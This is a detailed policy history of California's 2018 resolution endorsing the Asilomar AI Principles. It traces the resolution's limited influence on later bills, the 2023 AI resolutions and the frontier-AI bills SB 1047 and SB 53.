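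SB 10's definition required accuracy, reliability and an effort to minimise bias, but not an explanation of each score. The result could be a number or just the word "high". A tool could meet the definition without giving defendants a satisfactory explanation of why they had scored badly, which is the main requirement of principle 8. SB 10 was much more detailed than the principle but less demanding on this point. Only SB 10 was law, so nobody had to reconcile the two.

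SB 10 quickly led the Judicial Council of California to propose court rules, and the council cited its "obligation" under the new law to adopt them. A challenge by the bail industry put the law on hold and sent it to a referendum in November 2020, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (2020). Voters rejected the law, so it never took effect.

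Another statute, the California Legislature's *SB36* of 2019, addressed some of the same concerns. It required agencies to validate their pretrial assessment tools, which includes checking for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, by January 2021 and at least every three years after that. Any opponents of ACR 215 would have had little reason to seek a referendum on it, and they could not have forced one, since voters can use a referendum only against statutes.

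### Arguments for and against a resolution of this kind

The most obvious objection to ACR 215 is that it is too vague to change anyone's behaviour. Almost any AI company could say it supports all 23 principles, and the Legislature provided no way to test that claim. Legislators could also take credit for addressing existential risk without spending money or upsetting anyone. They pass many resolutions, which makes each one a weaker signal. Micheli, writing in the California Globe, counted 229 Assembly concurrent resolutions in the 2023–24 session.

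Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a different criticism soon after the conference. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" because they provide for transparency only when AI causes harm or is involved in a court's decisions. He argued that many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice. If he is right, people may not realise they have been harmed, and so may never ask for the explanation due to them under principle 7. The Legislature adopted the principles without changes, so it left this gap in place.

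Legislators can sometimes agree on a general aim long before they can write a sensible rule, which seems a fairly strong argument for a resolution on superintelligence. A statute on the subject as detailed as SB 10 would have been very difficult to draft in 2018, and a bad one could have done harm. A resolution let members acknowledge the issue with little risk. Jessica Cussins of the Future of Life Institute argued in the institute's announcement that California's support "helps establish a framework of shared values" between policy-makers, researchers and others.

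General principles may also age better than technical rules. More than six years after the conference, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the principles were as relevant as when they were developed. This is some evidence that a later legislator could still use them as a reference, although a text that specifies little can stay relevant more easily.

Resolutions have occasionally helped lead to binding law. In *Howard Jarvis*, the court described how Massachusetts and Virginia passed resolutions in 1793 asking for a constitutional amendment on lawsuits against states, which became the Eleventh Amendment two years later. California's Legislature urged the direct election of US senators in 1874, 1893 and 1900. Dozens of other states eventually made the same demand, and it became the Seventeenth Amendment. In both cases, legislators asked for a particular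 change and said who should make it. ACR 215 did neither, so someone would have had to turn one of its principles into a concrete proposal before it could lead to law in the same way.

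## Attempts to build on the resolution in California, 2018 to 2020

ACR 215 was not binding, but by the spring of 2019 a state oversight commission had cited it in a report, Assembly member Rudy Salas had copied all 23 principles into a bill, and Kiley had written a bill to follow up on the resolution. Both bills failed, as did a third bill that Kiley's depended on.

### What would count as an effect

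Evidence that the resolution affected later policy can be weak or strong. There are four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Similar content. A later law or report covers a subject that the principles also cover, such as privacy. This is very weak evidence, because FLI compiled its list partly from existing reports and many other people were writing about the same subjects.
2. Citation. Someone refers to the resolution in a later document. The writer must have known about it, but people often cite a text in support of something they have already decided.
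3. Copied wording. Someone puts the text of the principles into a new measure. This takes more commitment than a citation, especially in a bill, where the words could have legal consequences.
4. A changed decision. Someone with power does something that they would not have done without the resolution.

Reading a later document is enough to tell whether it cites ACR 215 or copies its wording. It is much harder to show that the resolution changed a decision, because nobody knows what California would have done without it. The best available test is whether the people who made the decision had other reasons sufficient to make the same choice.

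Wording copied from the principles also doesn't prove that a drafter relied on ACR 215. The principles were on FLI's website for more than a year before the Legislature endorsed them, so a drafter could have copied them from there without having heard of the resolution. The resolution might also have persuaded a legislator who never mentioned it in writing. But committee staff usually explain a bill's background and list related measures in their analysis, so they should normally mention a resolution that mattered much to the bill's author.

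### The Little Hoover Commission's report

On November 27, 2018, less than three months after staff filed ACR 215, the Little Hoover Commission, the state's independent oversight agency, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how California should prepare for AI. The report drew on a public hearing, two advisory meetings, and hundreds of articles and white papers. Four legislators sat on the commission, including Chad Mayes, a coauthor of ACR 215. Mayes may have told his colleagues about the resolution, though their staff could easily have found it themselves.

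The commission described ACR 215 in a sidebar that reproduced six of the principles, on exchanges between researchers and policymakers, explanations in court, personal privacy, shared prosperity, the importance of advanced AI, and superintelligence. It left out the principles on existential risk and self-improving systems. It described the resolution again in a chapter on whether lawmakers were preparing for AI. The endnotes for both passages cite FLI's web page, not the text of the resolution.

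The commission printed the principle on superintelligence but did nothing further with it. It illustrated general AI with films such as *The Terminator* and thought such AI was probably "several decades away or more". Its report's chapter on risks covers bias, privacy and facial recognition, and a separate chapter covers jobs. None of the report's ten recommendations deals with catastrophic risk.

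The commission did use the principles to support Recommendation 5, which asked state government, school districts, public universities and training providers to plan how to prepare workers for jobs that involve AI. One short-term goal was to work out the details of apprenticeships and other on-the-job training. The commission argued that sharing the benefits of AI broadly, "as embodied in the Asilomar AI Principles", "is already state policy", so state government should make such programmes "an early priority".

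The Little Hoover Commission treated the Legislature's endorsement as a reason for the state to act, although the endorsement had no legal force. But this argument was only about how soon the state should start, and the commission had plenty of other reasons to recommend training. Union representatives and labour economists had told it about the threat to jobs. In Recommendation 10, it also urged apprenticeships for workers whose jobs AI might displace or transform, without mentioning the principles. It would very probably have recommended training without ACR 215.

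The commission also missed good opportunities to use the resolution. It recommended that state agencies plan their use of AI "within an ethical framework", and that the state encourage AI research within one. It did not suggest the Asilomar principles as that framework, although the Legislature had just endorsed them as "guiding values". On privacy, it advised policymakers to look at principles from non-profit groups, companies, trade associations and Congressman Ro Khanna, but did not mention there that the Legislature already supported a principle on personal data.

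The commission found state government "underprepared to take the lead", with no clear leadership on AI. It surveyed 84 state agencies, and 25 replied. Of those that replied, 80% were not using AI, and nearly 23% intended to use it within ten years. The low response rate makes these figures unreliable, but they were consistent with the commission's other findings. The commission judged that, except for three parts of state government, including the Department of Technology, California had not kept pace with other states or even some cities. Vermont, for example, had set up a task force to recommend how the state should use and regulate AI, and New York City had one to examine the algorithms its agencies used.

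The commissioners knew about ACR 215 when they reached this verdict. They also asked the Governor and Legislature to "begin to formulate a policy agenda in early 2019", which suggests they did not think the 23 principles already provided one.

### AB 594 and the Asilomar principles

Legislators introduced several AI bills in early 2019, but only Assembly Bill 594 is known to have contained the Asilomar principles. Salas, a Democrat whom Plural Policy lists as a coauthor of ACR 215, introduced it on February 14 as a one-sentence placeholder stating that the Legislature intended to pass a law on AI. On March 19, Salas replaced the placeholder with a full proposal called the California Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020.

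This version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2019) would have required the Department of Technology to appoint a Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. It would also have created an eight-member advisory Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the new officer, the Secretary of Labor, four people appointed by the Governor, and one each appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The Governor's appointees would have had to include an AI professional from industry, a professor of AI and a representative of organised labour.

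The new commission would have had until January 1, 2022 to write a policy framework for AI. The framework had to include strategies for five aims:

- establish an ethical framework "informed by the 23 Asilomar AI Principles" and ensure that people use AI ethically
- raise living standards as far as possible and minimise suffering "for all humans"
- encourage state agencies to plan their use of AI
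- educate and train students and workers
- limit any harm to the labour market.

To make clear which principles it meant, the bill listed all 23 in a definition, without their titles. It would have added references to existential risk, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence to California's Government Code. The practical effect would have been modest, because commissioners could be "informed by" a principle and still reject it, and the bill specified that nobody had to carry out their recommendations unless the Legislature passed another law. Even so, the bill would have required a state body to consider the principles, which ACR 215 had not done.

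Salas likely found the principles through ACR 215, directly or indirectly. He had coauthored the resolution, and his statement in support of AB 594 used figures from the Little Hoover Commission's survey, so his office had probably read the report with the sidebar on the principles. FLI's list and the Legislature's copy are almost identical, so the wording of AB 594 doesn't show which one the drafters used. But other organisations had published principles for AI, and without the resolution Salas would have had no obvious reason to prefer these. ACR 215 therefore probably changed what went into one draft bill.

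In his statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 594* (2019), Salas wrote mostly about work. He cited a study of cancer diagnosis in which a pathologist made errors 3.5% of the time, an AI system 7.5%, and the two together 0.5%. He also cited a prediction that automation would eliminate 39 million American jobs by 2030, and complained that state agencies were adopting AI without an overall plan. The principles do not seem to have been his main interest, since he did not mention them, ACR 215 or any catastrophic risk.

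Committee staff made the connection for him in their analysis for a hearing on April 2, citing ACR 215 and describing the proposed ethical framework as "consistent with prior public policies supported by this Legislature". This is the clearest case from these years of officials using the resolution for its stated purpose of guiding later policy, but staff didn't suggest that the Legislature was obliged to follow it.

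Staff also gave eight of the principles as examples, on subjects such as privacy, human dignity and shared prosperity, but none from the final group of five on longer-term issues. A member who read only the analysis would not have learned that the bill mentioned superintelligence. Nobody, including FLI, had registered support for the bill or opposition to it by then, although the full text was only two weeks old and FLI may not have had time to respond.

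### How AB 594 lost the principles

Legislators amended AB 594 twice more. The version of August 30 is the one that both houses passed.

| Provision | March 19 | May 16 | August 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | All 23, in a definition | None | None |
| AI commission | Eight members, with a report due by January 1, 2022 | None | None |
| AI post in the Department of Technology | Director must appoint a Chief AI Officer by January 1, 2021 | Same | Director may designate a position |
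| Advice to the state's workforce board | Officer must provide it | Same | None |
| Guidelines on state government's use of AI | None | None | Department must adopt them by January 1, 2021 |

On May 16, the California Legislature removed the 23 principles from the bill by deleting its first two sections, which also contained the bill's name, the commission and the definition of AI. The drafters seem to have worked in a hurry, because the remaining section still cited a deleted section for the definition of "artificial intelligence".

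The reason for the change is not known, but legislators most likely wanted only one AI commission. Chau, the privacy committee's chair, was proposing another in Assembly Bill 976, and committee staff had warned in April against creating "duplicative commissions". The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, approved AB 976 on the same day that AB 594 lost its commission. Salas was a coauthor of AB 976, so he may have been content to let Chau's version go ahead. Legislators may also have wanted to save money, since even a commission with unpaid members has costs.

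If this is right, the principles could have disappeared without anyone objecting to them. They had been in the bill for 58 days, only to guide the commission, and had no function without it. The amendment should therefore not be read as a rejection of ACR 215. But if Salas or anyone else had cared strongly about the principles, they could have asked the new AI officer to apply them or tried to move them into AB 976, and there is no sign that anyone did.

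The amendments of August 30 are better evidence of how little weight legislators gave to ACR 215. That day the California Legislature put ethics back into the bill. It made the AI post optional but required the Department of Technology to adopt guidelines for state government's use of AI. These had to include standards for "the ethical use of artificial intelligence to benefit the public good", for finding projects that would increase efficiency, for incorporating new technologies, and for using AI to benefit workers. The first of these could easily have included a reference to the Asilomar principles. The drafters instead told the department to consider the recommendations of the Future of Work Commission, which Governor Gavin Newsom had recently created by executive order to study how technology affects workers and jobs.

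The Senate passed the bill on September 6 and the Assembly on September 9, according to the California Legislature's final text. Newsom vetoed it on October 2.

In the veto message, Newsom (2019) wrote that the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating new technologies such as AI, and that the Future of Work Commission was already examining AI's effects on work and the economy. Newsom concluded that legislation was "not necessary" to achieve the bill's goals. Legislators had added the reference to the Future of Work Commission only a month earlier, perhaps to make the bill more attractive to Newsom.

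The first reason is a fairly convincing objection to the optional post, since the department's director could presumably have given someone the job without a new law. It is a less convincing objection to the guidelines, because Newsom described the department's role as improving digital services and did not say who would set standards for ethical use.

The Asilomar principles had been out of the bill since May, so the veto does not show what Newsom thought of them, and his signature would not have put them into law. Newsom did not mention the principles or ACR 215.

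### Chau's commission and Kiley's standards

AB 976, whose commission probably displaced the one in AB 594, drew much more on the Little Hoover Commission than on the Legislature's resolution. Chau proposed an Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission, also with eight members, including the state's directors of technology and finance. It would have gathered public views on how AI could improve state services and, by November 1, 2020, proposed a plan for choosing demonstration projects and extending the successful ones.

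The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 976* (2019) traces these tasks to Recommendation 7 of the Little Hoover Commission's report. It concludes that Chau fully adopted two of the three purposes that the recommendation gave for an AI commission and folded the third, making better use of data science, into the others. It does not mention ACR 215.

Like the resolution, the Little Hoover Commission's report could not make law, but it proposed a new body, the type of member it should have and a list of its tasks, which Chau could turn into a bill within three months. ACR 215 endorsed 23 principles without proposing how to carry them out. The report strongly influenced AB 976, and no bill of that year shows a comparable influence from the resolution.

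FLI and the Little Hoover Commission were the two registered supporters of AB 976 when the privacy committee heard it on March 26. FLI wrote that the new commission would benefit from California's many experts outside government. It also favored starting with carefully monitored pilot projects, so that the state could deal with unexpected harm before using a system more widely. It suggested that legislators might later need to instruct the Department of Technology to adopt the commission's recommendations. Staff thought that decision should wait until the recommendations existed.

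FLI then went further and proposed that the commission, or one like it, develop minimum standards for the state's own use of AI. The standards would help to:

- foster accountability in government services
- prioritise safety and security
- protect residents' privacy
- monitor AI's effects across California, including on jobs and discrimination.

Kiley's *Assembly Bill No. 459* (California Legislature, 2019) contained almost exactly this, but in more detail. It would have required Chau's commission to recommend minimum standards by November 1, 2020, under the same four headings in the same order. Under accountability, for example, the standards would have had to cover human responsibility for AI tools, records of how government used them, explanations, and an appeals process.

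The appeals process first covered decisions "to use" AI tools. A correction in April changed this to decisions "made by" them. The change mattered because a person refused a benefit by an AI tool would usually want to challenge the refusal, and might not care whether the agency should have bought the tool.

In a statement included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459* (2019), Kiley wrote that the bill "builds on ACR 215" by ensuring that state government would use AI in a "fair, secure, ethical, and beneficial manner". He cited the resolution as evidence that California had "already established itself as a leader in AI policy". Four months earlier, the chair of the Little Hoover Commission had called AI a race that California "should be leading but is not".

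The bill mentions neither ACR 215 nor the Asilomar principles. It covers some of the same subjects, including safety, explanations and privacy, but nearly any standards for government AI would. It has no equivalent of the principles on existential risk or superintelligence. The closest provision is a very broad requirement to monitor "unforeseen consequences".

FLI's letter explains the contents of AB 459 better than the resolution does. Committee staff described FLI's suggestions and commented, "That is precisely what this bill does." It is unclear whether the letter or the amended bill came first, because Kiley amended the bill on March 25 and staff had the letter by the hearing on March 26. The two texts are so similar that Kiley's office and FLI had very probably discussed the standards.

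ACR 215 may have helped indirectly by giving Kiley and FLI a reason to work together in 2018, though that would be an effect of the campaign for the resolution more than of the Legislature's endorsement. Kiley was already interested in AI and might well have written a similar bill anyway.

### How the two bills died

Kiley's AB 459 could take effect only if AB 976 became law and created its commission by January 1, 2020. AB 459 stalled first, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it in 2019, according to the Assembly Committee on Accountability and Administrative Review's *Mid-Session 2019 Legislative Summary* (2019). Holding the bill meant declining to send it to the full Assembly for a vote. It formally died on February 3, 2020.

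AB 976 got much further. It passed the Assembly 78–0 on May 22, and no one voted against it in any roll call listed in LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission* (2019). Kiley and Salas were both coauthors. On August 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs that the committee considers together. The committee held the bill on August 30.

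Legislators also added guidelines on AI to AB 594 that day. They may have intended the guidelines as a cheaper substitute for Chau's commission, though this isn't stated in the surviving texts.

The committee did not have to give a reason for holding AB 976, and none is on record. The reason was probably cost, given the committee's job. Members apparently all supported the idea of an AI commission until they had to choose which bills to pay for. ACR 215 did not require that choice, so its unanimous support was a poor guide to how legislators would treat a follow-up bill that needed funding.

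A fourth bill, Senate Bill 348, also failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill, by Senator Ling Ling Chang, the principal coauthor of AB 459, proposed strategic plans for AI in state government and encouraged the appointment of AI advisers and officers, much as the Little Hoover Commission had recommended in several places. The failure of AB 459 was not a particular judgement on Kiley or the Asilomar principles, since bills backed by a more detailed official report failed as well.

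### The privacy committee's record of its own work

The privacy committee's summary of the 2017–2018 session is further evidence that the endorsement carried little weight. The summary lists an accessibility resolution but not ACR 215. Staff sorted the committee's measures under eight headings, none of them for AI, although drones had a heading with only three bills.

However, the summary shows signs of careless counting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave totals for the eight headings that add up to six fewer than the number of bills it reported receiving, so staff could have left out ACR 215 by accident rather than because they thought it unimportant.

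Staff still remembered the resolution in the spring of 2019, but they brought it up only when a bill's author had given them a reason to. The same consultant, Ronak Daylami, wrote the analyses of all three of that year's bills. In the analysis of AB 976, Daylami explained the state's interest in AI by describing the March 2018 hearing and quoting the Little Hoover Commission at length, but did not mention ACR 215. A week later, Daylami cited the resolution in the analysis of AB 594, a bill in which Salas had already included the principles. The analysis of AB 459 mentioned it only in Kiley's own statement.

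## Three more AI resolutions in the California Legislature in 2023

After the 2019 bills failed, legislators returned to the Asilomar principles in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Bill Dodd, a Democrat, asked the Legislature to endorse a set of AI principles from the White House. Assemblymember Bill Essayli, a Republican, wanted the federal government to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months. Josh Hoover, another Assembly Republican, asked his colleagues to endorse the Asilomar principles again. Only Dodd's resolution passed both houses.

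The dates and votes below come mainly from three legislative histories, Open States' *SCR 17* (2023), *AJR 6* (2023) and *ACR 96* (2023).

| | SCR 17 (Dodd) | AJR 6 (Essayli) | ACR 96 (Hoover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 30 | May 4 | June 12 |
| Aim | Endorse the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Urge a federal moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Endorse the 23 Asilomar principles |
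| Author and coauthors | 65 | 1 | 70 |
| Assembly privacy committee | 9–0, June 27 | No vote | 10–0, July 11 |
| Assembly | Voice vote, August 14 | No vote | 74–0, August 14 |
| Senate | 33–0, February 17 | No vote | No vote |
| Outcome | Filed August 23 | Failed | Failed |

### ACR 96 and the 2018 text

Hoover almost certainly knew about Kiley's resolution, ACR 215, and may well have worked on it. He joined Kiley's staff as Capitol Director in 2017, according to *Josh Hoover*, a profile by UC Center Sacramento, a University of California programme he had attended. He still had the job when he was preparing to run for a school board in November 2018.

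Hoover changed very little of the 2018 resolution. The 23 principles and the two operative clauses are the same, and the only substantial difference is in the recital on signatories. The 2018 version cited more than 1,200 researchers and an unspecified number of leaders in other fields. Hoover's version, as given in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), cites 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The number of researchers had grown by about half in five years.

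Hoover dropped the claim that all the researchers were among the world's leading ones, but he exaggerated everyone else's standing. An earlier tally in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* lists the equivalent group only as "others".

Hoover did not mention in ACR 96 that the Legislature had already endorsed the same principles, and he did not explain in his statement for the committee why it should endorse them again. He wrote that the resolution would provide a framework for public policy and guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. He named safety, fairness, privacy and accountability among its ethical principles.

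### The staff analysis and the extinction statement

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), a staff analysis for the hearing on July 11, shows more clearly what had changed since 2018. The committee's background paper of March 2018 had treated the "robot apocalypse" as something from films. In 2023, staff listed fears that the media had recently reported, from job losses and biased algorithms to "the end of the human race". They also quoted a one-sentence statement of May 30 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it.

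Staff then mistakenly wrote that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the May statement, even though principle 21, which they had printed a page earlier, is about "catastrophic or existential risks". They may have meant that Hoover didn't propose a particular response to the threat. Even so, a member who relied on their comments would have missed the most direct link between the principles and that summer's news.

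They also presented the principles as a way to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 principles mentions this. This emphasis is closer to the views of the Center for Humane Technology, a technology industry critic that staff quoted at length.

Staff suggested that legislators could use the principles when making decisions about facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decision tools. That was more or less the original purpose of ACR 215. But staff gave no example of the Legislature doing this since 2018, and did not connect the principles to any of the four AI bills they listed as related.

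No organisation had registered support for ACR 96 or opposition to it, not even the Future of Life Institute, which had backed ACR 215.

The committee put ACR 96 on the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures that the Assembly normally passes without debate. The Assembly voted 74–0 for it, with six members absent, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2023). This vote is even weaker evidence of interest than the votes on ACR 215, which members at least discussed on the floor.

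### Why ACR 96 stalled

The Senate referred ACR 96 to its Judiciary Committee on August 23, 2023, and took no further action. Because sessions last two years, the measure carried over into 2024. *California at the Forefront* (2024), a Senate Governmental Organization Committee paper for a hearing that February, lists it as pending. The measure lapsed when the session ended on November 30.

AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, wrongly marks the resolution as "enacted" on that date. The legislative history records no Senate vote or filing with the Secretary of State, and CalMatters lists the measure as failed. The error probably comes from treating the end of the session as the date of adoption.

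The Judiciary Committee recorded no explanation. Opposition to the principles seems unlikely, since the same committee had approved ACR 215 with no votes against, and 52 Democrats had put their names to Hoover's version. Timing may have mattered at first, because ACR 96 reached the Senate seven weeks later in the year than ACR 215 had, but senators then had most of 2024 to hear it.

Most likely, nobody thought ACR 96 mattered enough to need a hearing. The Legislature had never withdrawn its earlier endorsement, so a second one would have changed almost nothing, and no outside group had registered support for it. Both houses had also just adopted Dodd's AI resolution, which staff filed the day ACR 96 went to the Judiciary Committee. Hoover may also have stopped pushing for a hearing.

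### SCR 17 and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint, a 73-page white paper, in October 2022. It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17* (2023), this excludes Netflix's recommendations. It includes ChatGPT when a doctor uses it to help make a diagnosis, but not when someone uses it to help write a homework essay.

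The Blueprint has five principles, most of which overlap with the Asilomar list.

| Blueprint principle | Main content | Closest Asilomar principle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Effective Systems | Consult the public, test systems before and after deployment, and have outsiders evaluate them | 6 (Safety) |
| Algorithmic Discrimination Protections | Look for and reduce unjustified differences in treatment by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics | None, though 11 (Human Values) covers rights in general |
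| Data Privacy | Collect only necessary data, ask permission and limit surveillance | 12 and 13 (on privacy) |
| Notice and Explanation | Tell people when a system is in use and why it produced a result that affects them | 7 and 8 (on transparency) |
| Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback | Let people opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix problems | 16 (Human Control) |

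The White House illustrated its principles with real cases. A sepsis prediction model used at hundreds of hospitals performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff out with false alerts. In another case, a patient could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. None of the five principles is about superintelligence or self-improving systems.

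Dodd also asked the Legislature to promise more than Kiley had. According to the final text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), the Legislature affirmed its commitment to the Blueprint's principles in SCR 17 and committed itself to "examining and implementing" them in its legislation and policies on automated systems. Someone could later check whether legislators had kept this promise, which is hardly possible with a statement of support, but they set no deadline and assigned no committee to carry it out.

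The White House had said that the Blueprint was not binding or US government policy. Committee staff cited this to reassure members that endorsing a federal document would not help the federal government override California's laws.

The promise made little immediate difference. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had already written AB 331, a bill that drew on the Blueprint to regulate automated decision tools. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held it before the Assembly voted on SCR 17, and Dodd's own bill for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence was held in the Senate. Neither bill became law. As in 2019, legislators agreed on principles much more easily than they passed bills that might have put them into practice.

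### Did ChatGPT write SCR 17?

Dodd's office told committee staff that ChatGPT had drafted the resolution. In January 2023 the office gave the chatbot the text of a White House summary of the Blueprint and asked it for a concurrent resolution reaffirming California's commitment to President Biden's vision and the five principles. The office may have edited the draft before Dodd introduced it, and both houses adopted the resolution as introduced.

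SCR 17 may have been the first AI-drafted resolution that a US legislature adopted. But Congressman Ted Lieu had introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution in Congress four days before Dodd introduced SCR 17, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Government Technology's *California Legislature Adopts Resolution Drafted by AI* calls SCR 17 the nation's first AI-drafted resolution, but also names Dodd as the person who wrote the draft.

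Staff added two newer drafts to their analysis in case they were of historical interest. The draft from Google's chatbot, Bard, attributed five principles to the White House, including "human-centered design", that are not the Blueprint's. Staff printed it without pointing out the error.

### AJR 6 and the pause letter

Essayli copied most of his resolution from another Future of Life Institute document, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months so that labs and outside experts could agree on safety protocols. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

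The recitals in CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) follow the letter closely. Essayli kept the sentence "That point is now", a reply to OpenAI's remark that independent review of future systems might become important at some point. He also kept a warning against leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which has more force coming from an elected legislature.

The signatories asked the labs first, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs could not quickly arrange a pause themselves. Essayli instead urged the federal government, the usual audience for a joint resolution, to impose a moratorium immediately. He left out the letter's condition that a pause be verifiable and include all key actors, and its assurance that this would not be a pause on AI development in general.

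The omission led to some confusion in Assemblyman Bill Essayli's own publicity. In *AJR 6 Urges U.S. Congress, President to Pause AI Development* (2023), published by his office, he described the measure as a call to "pause AI development", which is far broader than halting the training of systems above a certain level. The reason he gave was the pace of progress, which he called "alarming and unprecedented".

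AJR 6 mentions the Asilomar principles because Essayli took the wording from FLI's letter, so the mention is not evidence that the 2018 resolution influenced him. The letter quotes principle 20, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and argues that nobody is doing so. Essayli copied the quotation and the description of the principles as "widely endorsed", but did not add that California's Legislature had endorsed them. That would have been a useful argument, because he could have asked members to act on a principle they already officially supported. He may not have known about ACR 215.

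AJR 6 went to the Assembly privacy committee on May 11 and never received a vote, although Essayli sat on that committee. It was still pending in February 2024, after a six-month halt starting in May 2023 would have ended. Essayli had no coauthors, but the Assembly revised the coauthor lists of the other two resolutions on the day it adopted them, a stage AJR 6 didn't reach, so their absence is only weak evidence that the resolution lacked support. Still, members had more reason to hesitate over AJR 6, since it asked for a specific restriction on an important California industry.

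### The standing of ACR 215 in 2023

Few people involved in these measures seem to have had ACR 215 in mind. The Assembly committee's analysis of SCR 17 does not mention it, although its list of related legislation goes back to 2021. The Senate's floor analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SCR 17* (2023), doesn't mention it either, so it did not remind senators voting to endorse five AI principles that the Legislature had already endorsed 23 others. Two weeks after the SCR 17 hearing, a different consultant to the Assembly committee did cite ACR 215, but in an analysis of Hoover's resolution, which copied ACR 215 so closely that it would have been hard not to mention it.

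A second endorsement could seem worthwhile partly because ACR 215, though it had no expiry date, recorded the opinion of members in 2018, and most public concern about AI came later. Hoover probably chose the Asilomar principles over the many alternatives because of his years with Kiley.

The Legislature as a whole preferred the Blueprint, but it never chose directly between the two resolutions. The Assembly adopted both on August 14, and the Senate did not vote on Hoover's. Republicans were, if anything, more supportive of the Asilomar principles. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) for ACR 96 lists 18 Republicans as author or coauthors, while SCR 17, which praises President Biden by name, had four.

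The bills are better evidence that legislators preferred the Blueprint to the Asilomar principles. Bauer-Kahan used the Blueprint for AB 331, and staff did not link any 2023 bill to the Asilomar principles. The Blueprint was probably more useful to legislators because it dealt with automated decisions about jobs, credit and healthcare, which they were already trying to regulate.

In September 2023 Governor Newsom signed an executive order on state government's use of AI. In their February 2024 paper, Senate staff called the order "the framework for California's approach". They mentioned SCR 17 and ACR 96 only in a long list of AI measures, which also included SB 1047, a new bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

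## California's laws on advanced AI, 2024 to 2026, compared with the resolution

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote California's two main bills on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53, a much weaker bill, exactly a year later. Senate staff cited the resolution, ACR 215, in an analysis of SB 1047. This is the first known case of officials using it to discuss a bill on catastrophic risk. SB 53 overlaps with several of the Asilomar principles, but the Legislature and its staff credited other sources for it.

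### The two bills

Both bills apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The main test is whether a developer used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) to train the model. Wiener said in early 2024 that the largest models up to then had probably used about a tenth of that.

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that both houses passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with the final text of SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025).

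| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of models above the threshold that cost over $100 million to train, and of some modified versions | Developers of models above the threshold; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What counts as catastrophic? | Mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model; comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident in which a model helps with such weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or evades control |
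| What must developers do? | Take reasonable care, follow a safety protocol, be able to shut models down, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Who checks? | An independent auditor, every year from 2026 | Nobody from outside is required |
| How quickly must they report incidents? | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
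| Who enforces it? | The Attorney General, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | The Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in who decides what is safe enough. SB 1047 would have let a court rule that a developer had not taken reasonable care, while SB 53 lets each large developer set its own approach. A developer with a weak framework would still comply with SB 53 if the framework covered the ten required topics and the developer described its practices honestly and followed them.

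*SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

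He then asked a group of experts to propose a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In a March 2025 draft, they recommended more disclosure by developers, outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, and asked lawmakers to consider a system for reporting dangerous capabilities, according to CalMatters. They published the final version, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June.

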